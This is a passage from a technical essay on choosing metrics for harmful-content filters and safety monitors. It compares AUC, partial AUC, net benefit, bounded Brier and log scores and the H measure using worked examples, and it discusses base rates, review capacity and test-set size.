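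Researchers rarely choose the limit that way. Tehabsim and colleagues kept 5% to allow comparison with earlier results, and treated 1% as the stricter setting for deployment. That is sensible for research, but neither number is based on how much harm a miss would do.

The same limit also implies different miss ratios for different filters. At an FPR of 5%, filter A is past its corner, on the long straight stretch to (1,1). That point is optimal only if a miss is exactly as bad as 2,500 false alarms. For filter B, the same FPR is optimal at any miss ratio from 53 to 19,000. This is Hand's objection to AUC on a smaller scale. It applies if the limit is only a stand-in for how bad false alarms are, but not if the limit is a real constraint, such as the number of false alarms that reviewers can get through.

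Some fields fix the TPR instead. Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs usually report the FPR at a TPR of 95%. That FPR is 5% for filter B and 87% for filter A. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss a doctor who wants to find at least 90% of cancers. They write that this reasonable-sounding goal could require very different thresholds, depending on the base rate and the FPR. With filter A, a TPR of 90% means flagging three quarters of all harmless messages, and anyone who learned that would probably give up that goal.

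### The area under part of the ROC curve

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of zero and some limit. Divided by the limit, it is the average TPR over all the FPRs up to that limit. (Other versions restrict the TPR, or both rates.)

| Limit on the FPR | Average TPR of A up to the limit | Of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 48% |
| 10% | 62% | 71% |

Partial AUC ranks A above B until its upper limit reaches an FPR of about 7%, although the ROC curves cross at 3.2%. A team that plans to run its filter at an FPR of 5%, and therefore computes the partial AUC up to 5%, would choose A, even though A catches 62% of harmful messages at that FPR and B catches 95%. The partial AUC misleads this team because it gives every lower FPR as much weight as the one the team plans to use.

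Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for partial AUC, since the FPR worth tolerating depends on the base rate and on the TPR it allows. Flores and colleagues add that it is unclear why all FPRs in the range should count equally. Both objections seem right for a filter that blocks messages, but they are less convincing for a monitor whose operator will get a false-alarm budget of a size not yet known. If every budget up to the range's upper limit is equally likely, partial AUC is this operator's expected TPR.

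Flores and colleagues also tried restricting the thresholds instead of the FPR. For calibrated scores, the area below one stretch of the ROC curve plus the area to its right gives an average loss over the cost shares in that range. But the weights within the range still depend on the filter's own scores, so Flores and colleagues advise against using this measure. For example, suppose a miss is as bad as 50 to 500 false alarms, so that the cost share is between 0.002 and 0.02. Filter A gives no message a calibrated score in that range, so the measure is undefined for A. Filter B gives one such score, 0.0187, so the measure would evaluate B only at the corresponding miss ratio of 53, where B is no better than having no filter.

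### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit makes the evaluator state the miss ratio. In the notation used here,

net benefit = π1·TPR − π0·FPR/R.

Net benefit is the share of all items that the filter correctly flags, minus the share that are false alarms, with R false alarms counted as one correct flag. Medical papers instead multiply the false-alarm share by t/(1 − t), where t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. The two conversions are equivalent because t equals the cost share c.

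Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of men with raised PSA, a blood marker, of whom 10% have an aggressive prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, which makes missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. One test has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 10%, so its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03. This is as good as finding three cancers per hundred men with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of zero for this doctor.

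The next table gives the net benefit of filters A and B when each runs at its corner, measured in harmful messages caught per million messages. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

| Miss ratio R | Filter A | Filter B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | −4,045 | −98,900 |
| 50 | 580 | −49 | −18,980 |
| 100 | 590 | 451 | −8,990 |
| 200 | 595 | 700 | −3,995 |
| 500 | 598 | 850 | −998 |
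| 1,000 | 599 | 900 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 945 | 900 |

A decision curve plots these columns. The curves of filters A and B cross at a miss ratio of about 140, where the two tie, and at 10,000 flagging everything beats filter A. Here, flagging nothing beats flagging everything up to a miss ratio of 999. Within that range, net benefit divided by the base rate is also the share of the operator's loss that the filter removes, which is the value of H with all its weight at that miss ratio, R.

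Vickers and colleagues would recommend a model only if it has the highest net benefit over the whole range of reasonable thresholds. They warn against the common mistake of finding the thresholds where a model does best and then advising people to use them. The evaluator has to set the range from the consequences of each error before looking at the curves. Otherwise the developer of filter B could favor it by claiming that each miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

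Net benefit treats a model's scores as probabilities, so it also penalizes bad calibration at the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than it had predicted. At the recommended threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44. They also computed the expected cost, which weights false positives and false negatives as net benefit does but lets the evaluator search the data for the best threshold. That threshold was 6%, presumably because the model's probabilities were too low. A hospital that used ADNEX without adjusting it would get the performance at 10%. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model, its probabilities improved, but some measures got worse, including accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold.

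They recommend reporting AUC, net benefit, a calibration plot and a plot of the scores in each class. Like Richardson and colleagues, they see no grounds for calling AUC misleading when the condition is rare, but they note that no value of AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They judge 32 measures by two tests, first whether the true probabilities get the best expected score, and second whether the measure either handles the costs of errors properly or leaves them out. Only F1 fails both tests. AUPRC and partial AUC fail the second because they bring in costs indirectly.

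The main drawback of decision curves is that they don't identify an overall winner when they cross, so some researchers average them. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, defines "integrated net benefit" as the area under the curve over a range of thresholds. For miss ratios from 50 to 500, the average net benefit is 589 for filter A and about 404 for B. A leads because the thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2% to 2%, which puts 71% of the weight on miss ratios below 140, where A is better. Flores and colleagues also object that net benefit holds the value of a catch fixed while the penalty for a false alarm varies, which doesn't suit every kind of disagreement about how serious each error is.

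### Averages over a stated range of costs

Flores and colleagues propose two scores for evaluators who can give a range for the cost share but not a single value. Both scores average the loss over that range only.

Let the range run from a to b, and let y be 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. Write clip(s) for the score s after raising anything below a to a and lowering anything above b to b. If every cost share in the range is equally likely and the operator sets the threshold at c, then

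average loss = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)).

This is the bounded Brier score. Its squares come from adding up losses over a range of c. The operator misses a harmful item whenever c is above the item's score s, and each miss adds a loss of 1 − c. Adding up these losses from c = clip(s) to c = b gives half the difference between (1 − clip(s))² and (1 − b)². The same method works for harmless items, starting from the other end of the range. An evaluator can therefore compute the average loss over the whole range from two squared errors.

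The bounded log score replaces the squared error with log loss, and it spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of R instead of over c. A range from 50 to 5,000 then gives as much weight to 50–500 as to 500–5,000. This seems the better choice for severe harms, where people think in orders of magnitude. (The theorems as published omit the factor of 2, which doesn't affect rankings, and a minus sign in the log version, which would reverse them if someone copied the formula directly.)

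These are the average losses per million messages for filters A and B with calibrated scores. The costs of one false alarm and one miss add up to 1.

| Range of miss ratios | Weight spread evenly over | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 500 | Cost shares (bounded Brier) | 406 | 588 |
| 50 to 500 | Orders of magnitude (bounded log) | 405 | 435 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Cost shares (bounded Brier) | 403 | 322 |
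| 100 to 1,000 | Orders of magnitude (bounded log) | 402 | 244 |

Doubling both ends of the range reverses the ranking. The ranking should depend on the range, since the range expresses the evaluator's judgment of severity. But this also means a bounded score is of little use without the reasons for its bounds.

Restricting the range of thresholds can reverse which of two tests or strategies scores better. Flores and colleagues repeated a 2017 simulation by Assel and colleagues of eight tests and strategies for a condition that 20% of patients have. The ordinary Brier score, which averages over all thresholds, was 0.41 for a highly sensitive test and 0.20 for assuming that nobody is ill (lower is better). But at a threshold of 5%, where missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the sensitive test had the highest net benefit of all eight, and assuming that nobody is ill had none.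 In line with net benefit, the Brier score bounded to thresholds between 5% and 20% was best for the sensitive test, at 0.12, and worst for assuming that nobody is ill, at 0.35.

In their breast cancer case study, one model did worst over all cost shares but best over the range that treatment guidelines imply. Its AUC of 0.591 was only the third highest of four, so choosing by AUC would have passed it over. It also did best on the bounded log score, with a loss about 20% lower than that of the other three. Moderate changes to the ends of the range left it in first place.

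Both measures penalize poor calibration, because they assume that the operator uses each score as a probability. Suppose again that filter A assigns 0.9 to its high-scoring messages and 0.1 to the rest. An operator with a threshold between 0.002 and 0.02 would flag everything, and the bounded Brier loss would rise from 406 to about 10,800, while AUC would stay at 0.80. Calibration errors add nothing to the loss if they leave every score on the right side of all the thresholds in the range. If A assigned 0.9 and 0.0001, for example, neither score would be a correct probability, but the loss would still be 406. This is a reasonable standard for a filter, because a team that would block a message at 2% doesn't need to know whether it is 38% or 90% likely to be a threat.

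Scores from a test set with a higher share of harm than the base rate of interest need correcting first. In their paper on clinical priorities, Flores and colleagues adjust a calibrated score to a new base rate by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new odds of harm to the old ones. On a test set that is half harmful, where the odds of harm are 1 to 1, A's high score would be 0.998, or odds of 600 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds of harm are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 0.6 to 1 and the score is 0.375. They then weight the harmful and harmless items in the average to match the new base rate.

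### The H measure with chosen weights

Net benefit at one threshold, the bounded scores and the H measure all start from the loss at a given cost share, but they weight the cost shares differently. The table rescales them so that a useless filter scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The Beta distribution in the fourth row puts about 90% of its weight on miss ratios between 50 and 480.

| Measure | Where the weight lies | Filter A | Filter B |
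|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at R = 100 | All at 100 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Bounded Brier score | 50 to 500, even over cost shares | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Bounded log score | 50 to 500, even over orders of magnitude | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| H with Beta(2.5, 275) | Mostly 50 to 480 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| H with the published default | Mostly below 10 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The choice between these measures matters much less once they weight the relevant cost ratios most heavily. An H measure with a Beta distribution concentrated on those ratios is as good a summary as a bounded score.

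H, in its usual form, still differs from the bounded scores because it measures a filter's performance after recalibration rather than as delivered. Both kinds of score are quick to compute, and a large gap between them means recalibration would help.

Hand and colleagues warn that the ranking given by any of the averages, including H, may not match what happens in practice if the operator uses one particular threshold, or if only a small range of thresholds is relevant. They see such measures as mainly useful when someone has to choose the classifier before knowing the threshold. A bounded score reduces the problem by narrowing the range, but it can't remove it. For example, all the averages in the table favour A, but a team that later settles on a miss ratio of 400 would have been better off with B.

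### How much a small test set can show

No choice of measure makes up for a test set that is too small, and rare harms need large ones at both ends.

Suppose a filter flags none of 3,000 harmless items. The 95% upper bound on its FPR is then about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, because a filter with that FPR would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in the test. An FPR of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. To show with the same confidence that the FPR is below 0.01%, an evaluator would need to test about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

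*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). Whenever the service flagged no harmless items, its estimated precision was 100% at any base rate. *SITO* handles this well by reporting a cautious precision, calculated from the lower confidence limit of the TPR and the upper confidence limit of the FPR. If a filter catches 30 of 50 harmful items and flags none of 3,000 harmless ones, the cautious precision is about 27% at a base rate of 0.1%.

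Measures that fix the FPR have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. With 3,000 harmless items, a limit of 0.1% allows three false alarms, and a threshold that produces exactly three could easily have a true FPR anywhere from 0.04% to 0.3%. Many tests are smaller. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates detectors of prompt injection, includes a set of tool outputs with 585 harmless items, so an FPR of 1% allows five false alarms. The study sets each detector's threshold on the same harmless items it uses for evaluation, and it acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator would have to fix the threshold in advance. Setting the threshold on one set and measuring the true and false positive rates on another avoids this bias.

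Harmless items are easy to collect, and even without labels, the share of traffic the filter flags gives an upper estimate of its false positive rate. The sample has to come from the traffic the filter will see, because the false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless items are in the test, as Abbasi and colleagues found.

Getting enough harmful items is the harder problem. If a filter catches 30 of 50, the 95% interval for its TPR runs from 46% to 72%. If it catches all 50, it could still miss about 6% of harmful items in use, which is a lot if each miss is a disaster. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer class, and note that more specific calculations now exist. With 200 harmful items, the 95% interval around a TPR of 60% extends about seven percentage points either way.

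These errors also affect the choice between filters. Suppose a test with 50 harmful messages finds that A catches 30 and B catches 47. If we treat the two TPRs as independent, the miss ratio at which the filters tie could be anywhere from about 100 to 260, even when both FPRs are known exactly. A team that puts the miss ratio at 150 can't tell from this test which filter to use.

Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance shouldn't decide such a choice. Someone in a hurry who has to pick one of two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference could be due to chance. This is right if the choice has to be made now, but a safety team can often label more harmful items before it commits to a filter. Vickers and colleagues agree that confidence intervals help to decide whether more research is needed.

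### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator should start with what happens after a filter flags an item. If moderators will read a fixed number of items, K, each additional harmful item caught replaces a false alarm in the queue. This avoids one miss and one false alarm, whose costs sum to 1 whatever c is. Flores and colleagues use this to show that, with K fixed, ranking filters by total cost is the same as ranking them by the number of harmful items among the top K.

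If the operator is free to choose the threshold, the evaluator needs a range for R. One practical way to get it is to ask the people responsible how many harmless messages they would be willing to block or read to stop one more harmful message. They will disagree. For Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian cancer model, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to miss ratios from 19 down to 1.5. Harms that differ greatly in severity, such as insults and credible threats, should get separate ranges and TPRs. The evaluator has to set the ranges before anyone sees the results.

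The evaluator also needs the base rate in real traffic, usually as a range too. Filters A and B tie when R equals 0.14·π0/π1, so the base rate determines the value of R at which they tie.

| Base rate | Miss ratio at which A and B tie |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,400 |
| 0.05% | 280 |
| 0.1% | 140 |
| 0.2% | 70 |
| 1% | 14 |

A twofold error in the base rate therefore matters as much as a twofold error in the weight given to a miss. Teams tend to debate the weight but take the base rate from whatever test set they have.

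Review capacity can override both. At its corner, filter B flags 50,900 of a million messages. If every flag needs a reader and the moderators can read only 5,000, about 93 of the messages they read from B will be harmful, compared with about 600 from A. A is then the better filter even if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If misses are that bad, though, the platform should probably look for more moderators, because switching to B and reading all its flags would catch one more harmful message for every 141 additional reviews.

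With these inputs, the evaluator can plot each filter's loss against R on a logarithmic scale, using the TPR and FPR at the thresholds the operator would use. The plot should include flagging nothing and flagging everything, because if either has a lower loss than a filter, that filter isn't worth running at that miss ratio. If the harm from a false alarm is fairly constant, it makes sense to measure the loss in false alarms. The evaluator should then redraw the curves for the lowest and highest plausible base rates, and for the ends of the confidence intervals of the TPR and FPR.

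A single number is safe to report if one filter has the lowest loss everywhere in the range. At base rates of 0.05% to 0.2%, A has the lowest loss for every R from 10 to 60, and B does for every R from 300 to 3,000, so any of the averages above would be a fair summary of either range. Neither filter is best throughout the range from 50 to 500. Any average over that range would hide from the team that the choice depends on whether a miss is worse than 140 false alarms, or 280 if harm is half as common as the team thinks. The evaluator should report those tie points with the plot and leave the choice to the people accountable for the misses and false alarms.
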